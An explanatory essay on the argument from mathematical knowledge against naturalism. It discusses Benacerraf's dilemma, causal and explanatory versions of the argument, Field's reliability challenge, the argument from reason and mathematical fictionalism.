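# The argument from mathematical knowledge against naturalism, and whether mathematical facts can explain what a purely physical mind believes

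## Naturalism, mathematical facts and the puzzle of how we know them

The argument from mathematical knowledge is an argument against naturalism, the view that only the natural world exists, with no God, souls or anything else supernatural. It starts from the premise, which nearly everyone accepts, that people know some mathematics. But numbers have no location and don't seem to affect anything. If human beings are physical creatures who learn about the world through their eyes, ears and brains, how did they learn anything about numbers? Some philosophers conclude that the mind is not purely physical, and some go further and conclude that naturalism is false.

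Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. His proof runs roughly as follows. If we multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so the list is missing a prime. No finite list can therefore contain all the primes. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509, and both of those are primes missing from the list.

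A student can follow this proof in her head in five minutes, and at the end she knows something about infinitely many numbers. Nobody did an experiment, and it is hard to think of one that would help. She has learned a mathematical fact, which is what a true mathematical statement states. A simpler example is the fact that 641 is prime.

### What naturalists believe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the word "naturalism" has no very precise meaning. Its current use goes back to a group of American philosophers, including John Dewey and Ernest Nagel, who wanted to bring philosophy closer to science. Few philosophers today like to call themselves non-naturalists, so they tend to define the word broadly or narrowly to fit what they already think.

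The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) distinguishes three versions of naturalism. Ontological naturalism holds that every entity is natural, which rules out gods and souls. Epistemological naturalism holds that all valid methods of inquiry are natural. Methodological naturalism holds that no standards are higher than those of science, though some of its adherents give the standards of mathematics equal authority.

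A person can hold one of these kinds of naturalism without the others, and mathematics shows this most clearly. The twentieth-century American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam were methodological naturalists who believed in numbers on scientific grounds, because the best physics can't do without them. They were also ontological naturalists if "natural" means "posited by natural science", but not if it means "located in space and time". On the spatiotemporal reading, anyone who believes in numbers outside space and time has abandoned naturalism before the question of knowledge comes up. The argument from knowledge is interesting only against a naturalist who is at least willing to consider believing in numbers, while still rejecting gods, souls and special mental powers.

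That refusal is an important part of epistemological naturalism, which Rysiew (2016), in *Naturalism in Epistemology*, describes as more a movement than a definite thesis. Roland (2009), in *On Naturalizing the Epistemology of Mathematics*, says its main motive is to explain our knowledge without "mysterious entities or faculties", and argues that mathematics defeats this project. Roland claims that a theory of mathematical knowledge can't be naturalistic, whether or not it counts our acceptance of pure mathematics as justified. If it doesn't, it implies that mathematicians should give up part of what they accept for non-mathematical reasons, and naturalists in Quine's tradition think philosophers have no right to demand that. If it does, it has to bring in things outside the scientific worldview or else revise mathematics anyway.

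The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about theories that do justify mathematics, which Roland defends by working through the leading accounts of mathematical truth. A survey like that can always miss a view nobody has thought of yet. Even if Roland is right, an ontological naturalist could keep naturalism by revising mathematics, though that would be a major sacrifice.

Methodological naturalists have a shorter answer. Gideon Rosen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that a philosopher who finds the textbook proof of Euclid's theorem insufficient is mistaken about what counts as a good reason in mathematics. This seems right as a reply to someone who doubts that we are entitled to believe the theorem. But even if we are entitled to believe it, we can still ask how following a proof puts a human animal in a position to be right about numbers.

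### Why physicalism is stricter

Physicalism is the view that everything concrete, minds included, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. The slogan version omits "concrete" and says that everything is physical. Numbers are a problem for that version, because it is unclear how 5+7=12 could hold in virtue of some arrangement of atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) raises this problem and describes several replies, one of which is to limit physicalism to the kinds of property that could depend on something physical. Including "concrete" in the definition has much the same effect.

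The usual argument for physicalism doesn't cover numbers, so exempting them need not be a dodge. Physicalists reason that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, a thesis called causal closure. Thoughts and desires cause bodily movements. So unless these movements always have two independent sets of causes, thoughts and desires must themselves be physical, or at least nothing over and above the physical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism points out, this reasoning applies only to things that have physical effects, and numbers arguably have none.

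Physicalism is only one kind of naturalism. In the later nineteenth century, after physicists had accepted the conservation of energy, many scientists held a nonphysicalist kind. They still believed in distinct mental forces, but insisted that these forces obey strict laws, as gravity does. David Chalmers, a contemporary philosopher who denies that consciousness is physical, uses "naturalism" in a similarly broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*.

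So suppose someone shows that a purely physical mind could not know that 641 is prime. Since people do know it, physicalism is false. Naturalism may survive, because the non-physical part of the mind might turn out to be one more law-governed piece of nature, and it would take a further premise to get from there to souls or to God. An argument can miss in the other direction as well. The bare existence of numbers outside space and time would refute a naturalist who had said that everything is in space and time, yet it would leave physicalism about concrete things exactly where it was. (What it takes for a mind to be "purely physical" is itself a matter of dispute.)

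### Platonism and ordinary mathematical talk

The puzzle about knowledge is sharpest for platonists. Platonism about mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines it, combines three claims:

- Existence: there are mathematical objects, such as numbers, sets and functions.
- Abstractness: these objects are abstract. An abstract object is one with no place in space or time and, on the usual view, no causal powers.
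- Independence: they do not depend on intelligent beings or on their language, thought and practices.

Despite the name, modern platonists aren't committed to Plato's views. The definition of platonism also doesn't say how people know mathematics. Older writers often included a special insight into the abstract realm as part of it, but Quine was a platonist and didn't appeal to any such insight.

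Much of the puzzle comes from the idea that numbers are independent of us. Corporations, laws and poems aren't physical objects in any simple way either, yet nobody finds it baffling that we know about them, since we made them and presumably learned about them by doing so. Platonists think numbers, by contrast, were there all along, and that 641 would have been prime even if no one had ever lived to count.

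The main reason to believe that numbers exist is how people talk when they do mathematics. John Burgess, a philosopher of mathematics at Princeton, compares the sentences "Evelyn is prim" and "Eleven is prime". Both seem to consist of a name followed by a description of the thing named. "Evelyn is prim" can't be true unless Evelyn exists, and by the same standard "Eleven is prime" can't be true unless eleven exists. Since "Eleven is prime" is true, eleven exists. The German logician Gottlob Frege first gave an argument of this form. Quine's version uses "there is" instead of names. Anyone who accepts at face value that there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010, namely 1009, has accepted that 1009 exists.

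This gets a platonist only as far as Existence. Abstractness needs separate support, some of which comes from the example of the student with her eyes shut. If numbers were somewhere in space, we would expect mathematicians to observe them or run experiments on them, and they don't. Some philosophers reject even Existence, holding that mathematical sentences are not strictly true or that their surface grammar is misleading. But rewriting the grammar of a whole discipline is a lot of work, and the reasons for doing it should convince a linguist who has no stake in the philosophy.

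### Benacerraf's dilemma

The modern form of the puzzle comes from *Mathematical Truth*, a paper by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (1973). Benacerraf set two conditions for any account of what makes mathematical statements true. It should treat mathematical language the way we treat the rest of language, and it should fit with a reasonable account of knowledge, so that we can see how people come to know the mathematics they do know. He objected that almost every account on offer met one condition at the expense of the other.

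Benacerraf compares another pair of sentences, "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and the first three greater than 17 are 28 (1+2+4+7+14), 496 and 8,128. The sentence about cities is true because certain cities exist and stand in a certain relation to New York. If the sentence about numbers works in the same way, it is true because certain numbers exist and stand in a certain relation to 17. Benacerraf called this the standard view. One of its advantages is that the same rules of logic apply to numbers and cities for the same reason. Combined with the claim that numbers are abstract and independent of us, it amounts to platonism.

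Benacerraf held that knowing a statement to be true requires some causal relation to the things the statement is about. In his example, Hermione is holding a black object and knows it is a truffle. Normally, the fact that it is a truffle helps to cause her belief that it is. Benacerraf thought we rely on something like this when we deny that a person knows something, because we often argue that nothing connected her with the facts in question and so she was never in a position to get the evidence. Knowledge of perfect numbers does not meet this condition if platonists are right about what kind of thing a number is, because then the number 28 has never caused anyone to believe anything.

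Another approach starts with how mathematicians come to know things, which is mostly by proof. Suppose that mathematical truth consists in following, by fixed rules, from axioms that people have laid down. Then mathematical knowledge is not very mysterious, since people can write proofs down and check them. Benacerraf called such accounts "combinatorial". One technical difficulty comes from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. If truth is provability, those statements are neither true nor false. A defender can accept this consequence or loosen the rules of proof.

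Benacerraf's deeper objection is that it is unclear why following from stipulated axioms should make it *true* that there are three perfect numbers greater than 17. Stipulations can turn out to be inconsistent, and even consistent ones need not be true. Bertrand Russell had compared postulating what one wants to theft rather than honest toil. Benacerraf thought this too kind to postulation, because "with theft at least you come away with the loot".

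Nearly all discussion of the dilemma concerns its problem for platonism. Since about 1991, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, writers have mostly used the name "Benacerraf's dilemma" for that problem alone. The problem originally rested on a causal condition on knowledge, which soon fell out of favor. Philosophers who proposed causal theories of knowledge had typically meant them to cover empirical matters, not mathematics. Hartry Field later restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. He demanded that platonists explain why mathematicians are so reliably right.

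Benacerraf drew no conclusion against naturalism. He hoped someone would find an account that met both demands. In a footnote he left open whether Hermione's state of knowledge is physical, psychological or something else, requiring only that the thing she knows about helped produce it. Turning his puzzle into an argument about physical minds requires a further premise, that the mind lacks access to numbers because it is physical.

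### Causing, grounding and explaining

Whether anything cuts a physical mind off from mathematical facts may depend on what sort of connection knowledge needs. The most familiar sort is causal. When Hermione sees a cat on a mat, light bounces off the cat and reaches her eyes, activity in her brain follows, and she believes there is a cat there. The cat's being on the mat caused her belief.

Grounding is a non-causal kind of dependence, in which one fact makes another obtain. The philosopher David Lewis described a picture made of dots on a grid, which is symmetrical because of where the dots are. Their arrangement makes the picture symmetrical without causing it to be. Nothing travels from the dots to the symmetry, and the symmetry doesn't appear a moment later.

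Grounding is easy to confuse with supervenience, the weaker relation Lewis was using the picture to illustrate. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The symmetry supervenes on the dots because two pictures with their dots in all the same places can't differ in symmetry. Arithmetic also supervenes on the physical world, but only trivially. Since 5+7=12 is true in every possible world, it is true in any two worlds that match physically, and this gives us no reason to infer that atoms make it true.

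To explain something is to say why it is so. The explanation often names a cause, and sometimes, as with the symmetrical picture, it names a ground. When a woman waves her arm to hail a taxi, her arm goes up because she wants a taxi. A brain state also sends the signals to her muscles, but her arm would still go up if a different brain state embodied the same desire, and it would stay down without the desire. Some philosophers therefore say that the desire explains the movement while the brain state causes it. Others reply that the desire is a cause in its own right. Both agree that the desire explains the movement, so we can be confident that something explains an event and still be unsure whether it is a cause.

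The same gap exists for numbers. A child can check whether 641 is prime by dividing it by the nine primes from 2 to 23. There is no need to try the next prime, 29, because 29 times 29 is more than 641. Every division leaves a remainder, so the child concludes that 641 is prime. Pencil marks and nerve cells cause this belief, but is the fact that 641 is prime also part of why the child holds it? If only causes can explain, and platonists are right that numbers cause nothing, it is not. If some explanations are not causal, the answer isn't obvious.

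## The argument stated with causes and then with explanations

Suppose the child gets all nine divisions right and so knows that 641 is prime. An opponent of naturalism can build a short argument on ordinary knowledge like this, using only causal connections between the fact and the child:

1. If naturalism is true, human minds are purely physical.
2. Mathematical facts cannot causally affect a purely physical mind.
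3. People know facts of a given kind only if those facts causally affect their beliefs.
4. People know some mathematical facts.
5. Therefore, naturalism is false.

The conclusion follows. If naturalism were true, the child's mind would be purely physical (by 1). The fact that 641 is prime would then have no causal effect on it (by 2), so the child would not know that fact (by 3). The same would be true of everyone else and every other mathematical fact, which contradicts 4. A naturalist must therefore reject at least one premise. Most of the dispute concerns premise 2, the isolation premise, and premise 3, the link premise.

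Premise 1 has some support in how naturalists describe themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central thought in ontological naturalism is that everything in space and time is identical to or constituted by something physical. But nonphysicalist naturalists such as Chalmers will reject premise 1, and against them the other premises show only that physicalism is false, which they already accept.

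The isolation premise looks very hard to deny here because, on the usual view, abstract objects have no causal powers. But if that is the reason for accepting it, the premise applies to every mind, whether or not it is purely physical, since something with no causal powers can't affect a soul any more than a brain. Anyone who accepts the link premise and believes in mathematical knowledge would then face the same problem whatever minds turn out to be. So an opponent of naturalism who uses the causal form needs to explain why numbers could act on an immaterial mind but not on a physical one.

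### Why the causal theory of knowledge lost support

Benacerraf took his causal condition from a theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967. Clarke-Doane points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (2016) that Goldman limited the theory to empirical propositions from the start. An opponent of naturalism could still extend it to mathematics if it worked well everywhere else, but it doesn't.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Burgess and Gideon Rosen object that the causal theory of knowledge has a problem with knowledge of the future. A woman who puts a tray of water in a working freezer at night knows that there will be ice in the morning, but the ice didn't cause her belief, because it doesn't exist yet. A defender of the theory can loosen it to allow for common causes, since the freezer will produce the ice and seeing the freezer at work helped produce her belief.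 This change accounts for her knowledge of the ice but not for knowledge of arithmetic, because nothing causes 641 to be prime.

The causal theory of knowledge needs a different repair to handle generalisations. A chemist knows that copper conducts electricity, including copper that nobody will ever dig up, but only a few samples caused that belief. To count it as knowledge, a defender of the theory has to allow some logical or evidential link between the tested samples and the rest. But a proof is a chain of logical links, so it becomes hard to say why a proof shouldn't connect a student with the primes. Clarke-Doane adds that events far away in space and time are also a difficulty for the theory. Almost everyone, including Goldman, has now rejected it for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

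David Lewis thought the purpose of a causal condition on knowledge was to make beliefs depend on the facts. If Hermione had been holding a lump of coal, different light would have reached her eyes and she would not have believed she had a truffle. But 641 is necessarily prime, so there is no possibility in which the child's belief would need to be different. Lewis concluded that causal accounts of knowledge are fine in their place, but that "if they are put forward as general theories, then mathematics refutes them".

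Koons, in *Epistemological Objections to Materialism*, gives an example that counts against Lewis. Physicists prefer simple and elegant laws. Suppose that God chose the laws of nature to encode a set of dietary rules, and that these laws happened to be elegant. Physicists guided by elegance would then reach true and justified beliefs about the laws, but by luck. Koons argues that this would still be luck even if God's intention were metaphysically necessary and the physicists' taste for elegance were equally fixed, because the causal connection would still be missing.

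The example shows that a lucky belief doesn't become knowledge just because it is necessarily true. A student who tosses a coin and concludes that 641 is prime doesn't know it either, even though her belief could not have been false. It is much less clear that what is missing has to be a cause. The student lacks a proof, and we could describe what is wrong with her belief without mentioning causes.

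Some philosophers, including Penelope Maddy and W. D. Hart, suggest that a causal condition still holds, but only for direct knowledge, the kind that doesn't rest on inference. We could then know most theorems without meeting the condition, provided we had some way of knowing the axioms. McGinn, in *Against Causal Epistemology*, considers the causal approach misguided in every domain, including ordinary knowledge of the physical world. In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, Hart calls it "a crime against the intellect" to hide Benacerraf's problem behind worries about causal theories, because the real puzzle is how a natural creature could know about abstract objects at all.

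### Field's reliability challenge

In 1989, Hartry Field restated the puzzle as the reliability challenge. Platonists believe that, for almost any mathematical sentence, if mathematicians accept it, then it is true. For example, mathematicians accept "641 is prime", and 641 is prime. Their beliefs match the facts too often for this to be chance, and Field asked platonists to explain why.

Field thinks platonists have put mathematicians in the position of a woman in Ohio who writes down every morning what a certain family in Lisbon is having for breakfast. She is nearly always right, though she has never been to Lisbon and has no source of news about the family. We don't need a definition of knowledge to find this baffling, and if we became convinced that no explanation was possible, we would start to doubt that she was right.

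*On Benacerraf's Dilemma, Again* (Panza 2017) notes that Field thinks a platonist has less to explain once mathematics is in axiomatic form. If mathematicians derive everything else from a few axioms, the platonist only has to explain why the sentences they take as axioms tend to be true. Panza replies that the platonist must also explain why the rules of deduction lead from truths to further truths. Panza also thinks that the challenge is plausible only for beliefs that belong to widely accepted theories, since mathematicians have plenty of hunches and disagree about many of them.

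Field grants the platonist at the start that the mathematical objects exist, that the standard theories are true of them and that there may be good reasons to believe in them. So platonists can't dismiss him as a sceptic who would doubt anything. They also don't need to have an explanation ready. As Clarke-Doane observes, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work. Now we can at least sketch how vision works and how it evolved, and the sketch explains why we are right about the chairs and trees around us. (It relies on observation, so it would not persuade someone who doubted all observation, but Field isn't asking for that.) He objects that such an explanation seems impossible *in principle* for mathematics.

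Baras (2017) gives two reasons for thinking that the platonist's correlation between mathematical beliefs and mathematical facts has no explanation. Nobody has one at present, and the beliefs and the facts are supposed to be causally and metaphysically independent of each other. The second reason is more serious, because an explanation that nobody has now might still be found. Field (2005) put the same worry in terms of luck, arguing that a theory is in trouble if it would be a huge coincidence for our beliefs about its subject matter to be correct.

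Field's challenge differs from the link premise. Field wants an explanation of why mathematical beliefs match the facts, which need not be an explanation of the beliefs by the facts. Mark Balaguer's "full-blooded platonism" shows the difference. On this view, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so any consistent theory is true of some objects. If mathematicians had chosen different consistent axioms, those would have been true too, of different objects. Mathematicians' beliefs therefore match the facts as long as they are consistent, even though the facts play no part in producing them. Field himself accepts that a view like this answers the challenge.

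The challenge also leads to a more modest conclusion than the numbered argument. Field says that if reliability has no possible explanation, that tends to undermine belief in mathematical objects, whatever else supports it. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that anything is false. To turn it into an argument against naturalism, one would have to add that platonism is true and that our mathematical beliefs are acceptable as they stand.

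### The explanatory form

An opponent of naturalism who likes Field's emphasis on explanation, but still wants a deductive argument, can replace "causally" with "explanatorily":

1. If naturalism is true, human minds are purely physical.
2. Mathematical facts cannot explanatorily affect a purely physical mind.
3. People know facts of a given kind only if those facts explanatorily affect their beliefs.
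4. People know some mathematical facts.
5. Therefore, naturalism is false.

A fact explanatorily affects a belief when it is part of why the person holds the belief, whether or not it is a cause. The conclusion follows as before.

This wording is a reconstruction. The closest published argument, in Koons's *The General Argument from Intuition* (2018), concerns intuitions, meaning beliefs that don't rest on inference, the senses, memory or testimony. An example is the belief that every whole number has a successor. Koons argues that if naturalism is true, unguided natural selection produced our faculties, in which case our intuitions have no connection with the facts, "either causal, metaphysical, or constitutive". But intuitive knowledge requires such a connection, and we have intuitive knowledge. Koons concludes that naturalism is false and adds that God probably exists.

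Koons comes nearest to the explanatory form of the argument in the list of permitted connections, since a "metaphysical" connection needn't be a cause. Less formally, a contributor to *new infidels discussion on naturalism* (2008), a post on the philosopher Victor Reppert's blog, suggests that people who dislike saying that abstract objects cause things could speak of "influence" instead.

To support the link premise, Koons imagines a drug that gives people random mathematical convictions. One in a hundred people who take it happens to get the right answer to some question. That person has a true belief and no reason to distrust it, but most of us would deny that it is knowledge.

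Koons has more trouble with isolation. He argues that our ancestors never met an infinite collection and gained nothing from having true beliefs about one, so natural selection can't explain why we understand the infinite series of numbers. Perhaps it can't do so directly, but natural selection only explains how people came to have their brains. A brain with general abilities to count, speak and reason might still become connected with new facts later, for instance when its owner works through Euclid's proof. Ruling that out takes an argument about what a physical mind can and can't do, which is what premise 2 of the reconstruction requires.

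### What the new wording changes

Whatever causes a belief helps explain why the person holds it, though perhaps some things that help explain a belief don't cause it. Stating the argument with explanations instead of causes therefore makes the link premise weaker and the isolation premise stronger.

The explanatory link premise follows from the causal one, and a person can accept it without believing in a causal theory of knowledge. It deals fairly well with the chemist. That copper conducts electricity is arguably part of why the samples conducted it, and so part of why the chemist believes it, even if a generalisation is an odd thing to call a cause. It does no better with the freezer. Tomorrow's ice is no more an explanation of the woman's belief tonight than it is a cause of it. A defender has to make an exception for the future, or else settle for something looser, such as a shared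 explanation of the ice and the belief. (Whether knowledge requires even this much is a large question of its own.)

The isolation premise now has to exclude every way a mathematical fact might help to explain a belief. The definition of an abstract object is no longer enough, because facts about a thing with no causal powers might still explain something. Koons himself gives a reason to doubt the premise. To show that necessary truths can explain contingent ones, he points out that we use facts about numbers of combinations to explain statistical regularities, and he mentions poker hands. A standard pack yields 2,598,960 five-card hands, of which 624 contain four of a kind. This helps to explain why card players rarely see four of a kind, and presumably why they come to believe it is rare.

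Koons could answer that the players' belief is about cards and that beliefs about pure numbers are different. He would then need to explain why mathematical facts can help explain what card players believe but not what a child doing long division believes. Some philosophers go further and hold that physical facts depend on mathematical ones. Knowles argues in *Platonic Relations and Mathematical Explanations* that a well-known argument for platonism relies on that claim.

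It is tempting to take the easier version of each premise, which means the causal isolation premise and the explanatory link premise. Then the argument is invalid. Suppose the fact that 641 is prime helps to explain the child's belief without causing it, much as the positions of the dots explain the symmetry of Lewis's picture. The fact has no causal effect on the child, so the causal isolation premise can be true. It has an explanatory effect, so the child meets the condition in the explanatory link premise. The child can therefore know that 641 is prime and have a purely physical mind. The four possible combinations are these:

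| Link premise | Isolation premise | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Yes |
| Explanatory | Explanatory | Yes |
| Causal | Explanatory | Yes, but both premises are the harder versions |
| Explanatory | Causal | No |

One could repair the invalid combination by adding that only causes explain beliefs. But that claim, together with the causal isolation premise, gives the explanatory isolation premise again.

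Restating the argument in terms of explanations instead of causes helps against naturalists whose only objection was that causal theories of knowledge are out of date. It helps very little against a naturalist who thinks that mathematical facts explain beliefs without causing them, because this naturalist rejects the explanatory isolation premise for the same reason they rejected the causal link premise.

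Stating the argument in terms of explanation also makes the words "purely physical" relevant. An opponent of naturalism can now argue that physical causes fully explain whatever a purely physical mind believes and leave nothing for mathematics to explain. That claim is controversial, but it concerns physical minds in particular, whereas the fact that numbers cause nothing would be a problem for souls as well.

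All this assumes that "cause" is narrower than "because". McGinn's *An Audacious Solution to the Mind-Math Problem* uses a much broader idea of causation, and suggests that our genes may build the brains they do because of certain mathematical truths. If we use "cause" that broadly, the causal and explanatory forms are the same argument, and the isolation premise is open to doubt in both.

### The argument from reason

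Arguments of this kind are older than Benacerraf's paper. Van Dyk's *Microphysicalism and Rationality* (2020) describes the "argument from reason" as a family of arguments that usually aim to show that naturalism or physicalism is incompatible with rational inference. The most famous modern version is in C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* (1947).

*Causes and Reasons* (2024), a critical essay by Miklós Szalai published by Internet Infidels, sets out Lewis's reasoning. When we infer something, we suppose that we reach the conclusion because it follows from the premises. But if naturalism is true, our neurons produce the conclusion according to physical laws, which operate regardless of what follows from what. So we can't trust our reasoning, including any reasoning that led us to naturalism.

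In 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised Lewis's argument in a talk at Oxford. She asked why the same process can't be both a chain of natural causes and a piece of valid reasoning. If a man has good reasons and they are genuinely his, she held, his thought is rational whatever its causes. In response, Lewis published a revised edition in which he mostly changed "irrational" causes to "non-rational" ones, and claimed only that naturalists face a grave difficulty in making sense of reason.

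Reppert has since divided the argument into six, one of which comes very close to the explanatory form. In *Argument from the Psychological Relevance of Logical (and mathematical) Laws* (2005), he considers someone who concludes that Socrates is mortal from the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. Reppert argues that this is a real inference only if the laws of logic are "relevant to the production of the conclusion". He doesn't say that they must be causes. Being relevant in this way looks a lot like helping to explain why the person reaches the conclusion, so this is a link premise for logic. He also supplies an isolation premise, since he holds that the laws of physics determine what a brain does, so far as anything does, and the laws of logic do not.

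The same post raises a separate difficulty about necessity. A brain might track what *is* true because it responds to its surroundings. But we also know that some things *must* be true, for instance that 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and nothing in our surroundings seems to differ depending on whether a truth is necessary. Richard Carrier, one of Reppert's critics, argues that logical laws describe how a truth-finding machine works, much as the laws of aerodynamics describe how flying machines work. Reppert answers that this makes logic contingent, and asks what in reality makes some computations correct and others incorrect.

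A commenter on *The relevance of logical laws* (2023), where Reppert reposted the argument, objects that animals get by without thinking about other possible worlds, and that a brain needs only limited inductive reasoning in order to act. That may well explain how animals survive, but it doesn't explain our knowledge of Euclid's theorem, since no number of examples would establish that the primes never run out. The Internet Infidels essay makes a more promising suggestion that logical laws may be basic conventions of human language, which we could know without insight into other worlds. Szalai admits that this view has its own problems and offers it only as an option that Reppert hasn't ruled out.

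The argument also raises the question of how logical laws relate to thinking. Reppert (2009), in *Victor Reppert on What Governs Reason*, holds that we need to recognise the correctness of the rules we reason by, and doubts that such rules could govern a physical mind. *The Argument from Reason (2)*, a post on the Secular Frontier blog, replies that laws of logic aren't rules for drawing inferences. "It is raining" entails "It is raining or the moon is cheese", but nobody should spend time forming beliefs of that sort. This counts against the idea that logic governs our thinking. It leaves open the weaker claim that when somebody draws a valid inference, its validity is part of why they draw it, and the explanatory form of the argument needs only that claim.

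Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, traces the argument back to Plato's *Phaedo*. There, Socrates complains about philosophers who would explain why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews. He says the real explanation is that the Athenians condemned him and he thought it right to stay. Taliaferro thinks this is sound and applies it to arithmetic. If someone asks him for the smallest perfect number, he says "6" because he has reasoned that 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. In his view, an explanation that left out this reasoning would omit the most important part.

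The philosopher Peter van Inwagen objects to arguments like this on the grounds that a principle of logic is an abstract object, and abstract objects "don't exert influence on things". Taliaferro is willing to grant that the fact about 6 has no causal power, but says that his *grasping* of it does. This is a reasonable reply to van Inwagen, but a physicalist can say the same and add that the grasping is a brain process.

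Taliaferro rejects that addition on other grounds, because he thinks no search of a brain would reveal a thought. That still leaves the question of whether the fact that 6 is perfect is part of why he grasps it. If it is, an abstract fact can explain without being a cause, and the dispute is about why such facts couldn't also help explain what a physical mind believes. If it isn't, the fact doesn't help explain his answer, and an immaterial mind fails to meet the link premise too.

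### Field's conclusion and Plato's

Most philosophers who worry about knowledge of numbers don't conclude that naturalism is false. They use much the same materials to argue against platonism. That is possible because the following five statements can't all be true:

- Naturalism is true, and human minds are purely physical.
- Platonism is true, so mathematical facts concern abstract objects that don't depend on us.
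- Facts about such objects can't affect a purely physical mind.
- Knowing facts of a given kind requires those facts to affect one's beliefs.
- People know some mathematical facts.

("Affect" can be read causally or explanatorily, as long as it is read the same way throughout.) Any four of these imply that the remaining one is false. Logic alone doesn't determine which one to reject, and philosophers have rejected each of them. Field's own challenge doesn't need the statement about what knowledge requires, but he uses the rest of the conflict against platonism and denies that mathematics is strictly true. Lewis and Goldman would say that mathematical knowledge needs no causal effect.

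Plato rejected what we now call naturalism. Feser (2020), in *The access problem for mathematical Platonism*, points out that Plato knew we can't come to know abstract things the way we come to know chairs. That is why Plato held that the soul is immaterial and that it knew the Forms, the eternal and perfect originals of things, before it entered a body. If this is right, our knowledge of numbers is evidence against naturalism. Feser says that objecting to platonism because it fits badly with naturalism assumes that naturalism is true, which is the very thing in dispute.

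Plato also understood explanation more broadly than most naturalists do. He thought we can explain a thing by its purpose, or by the Form it "participates" in, as a drawn triangle participates in the Form of Triangle. Neither kind of explanation involves one material object pushing another. Feser concedes that a platonist must still show how any of this gives us access to numbers.

His complaint is fair against anyone who simply starts from naturalism. It is less effective against Field, whose challenge allows any explanation, including one that mentions souls. If a soul once saw the Forms, we can still ask how it saw them and why it saw them correctly. Feser also passes on a remark by the philosopher James Robert Brown, who points out that nobody has a clear account of how brain activity produces the conscious experience of seeing a chair, yet hardly anyone doubts that chairs exist for that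 reason. Brown asks why a similar gap should make us doubt that numbers exist. The parallel is only partial, because we know a great deal about how light carries information from a chair to the brain, and there is nothing comparable for numbers.

Feser doesn't accept Plato's solution. He follows Aristotle, who argued that Forms could not make anything happen. A match lights when somebody strikes it, but nothing can happen to an eternal, unchanging Form to make it act. And if the Form of Triangle produced triangles merely by existing, there would always have been triangles. Adding a third thing that knows the Forms and passes its knowledge on to us doesn't help, because we then have to explain how it came to know them. Feser is more sympathetic to the view that numbers are ideas in the mind of God, who can act. Accepting this view also means giving up platonism as defined here, since numbers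 would depend on a mind.

If Clarke-Doane is right, a naturalist who wants to avoid the conflict by changing the subject matter of mathematics may need to do more than stop believing in abstract objects such as numbers. He argues that Field's challenge arises whenever mathematical truths are independent of human minds and languages, even if there are no special mathematical objects. A similar problem arises in ethics, where people can believe in objective moral truths without believing in special moral objects.

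## Whether there are mathematical facts that cause nothing

The isolation premise is plausible because most people who discuss it think of mathematical facts as real, non-physical, and unable to cause anything. A naturalist can deny any part of that description. Field denies that there are mathematical facts, some Aristotelians and physicalists place them in the physical world, and a few platonists hold that numbers cause things.

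### Fictionalism

Field agrees with platonists about what "641 is prime" means, but he doesn't believe in numbers, so he thinks the sentence isn't true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) compares such sentences to "The tooth fairy is generous", which is untrue because there is no tooth fairy. Field's view is called fictionalism, but fictionalists don't have to think that mathematics is much like a novel.

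Fictionalists still need to tell good arithmetic from bad. *Are there numbers?* (2002), a set of lecture notes, presents Field's answer that "2+2=4" is true according to standard mathematics and "2+2=5" is not. Similarly, Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street according to the stories, and a reader who puts him in Oxford Street is mistaken.

The usual case for fictionalism works by elimination. Fictionalists agree with platonists that mathematical sentences, taken at face value, are true only if numbers exist. They rule out physical and mental numbers, and then deny that anything is abstract. The last step is the hardest for them, and according to the Stanford entry they have no compelling argument for it. Mark Balaguer, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Mathematics*, concludes that only fictionalism and his own full-blooded platonism survive all the objections, and that we have no good reason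 to prefer either. If we have no good reason to reject fictionalism, that is a problem for the argument against naturalism, because its fourth premise, that people know some mathematical facts, is true only if fictionalism is false.

An obvious objection is that mathematics could hardly be so useful, for example in building bridges that stay up, if it weren't true. Field replies in his 1980 book *Science without Numbers* that, to be useful, mathematics only needs to be conservative. A mathematical theory is conservative if adding it to premises about non-mathematical things never lets us derive a conclusion about non-mathematical things that didn't already follow from those premises.

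Suppose a bowl holds exactly three apples, exactly two pears, and no other fruit. Most of us would add 3 and 2 and conclude that it holds five pieces of fruit. But we can state all this without numbers. "There are exactly three apples" becomes "there is an apple, and another apple, and another apple, and no further apple". If we restate the claim about the pears the same way, we can deduce by logic alone that there is a piece of fruit, and another, and so on up to the fifth, and then no more. Arithmetic is faster, but it adds no information about the fruit that wasn't already in the premises.

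Numbers shorten the reasoning far more when the quantities are large. If a hall has 17 rows of 24 chairs, anyone who can multiply can work out that it has 408 chairs. Without numbers, just stating that there are at least 408 chairs takes 83,028 clauses to specify that each chair is different from every other. The philosopher Carl Hempel called mathematics a "theoretical juice extractor" because it can extract only the information our assumptions already contain, though that may be far more than we expected.

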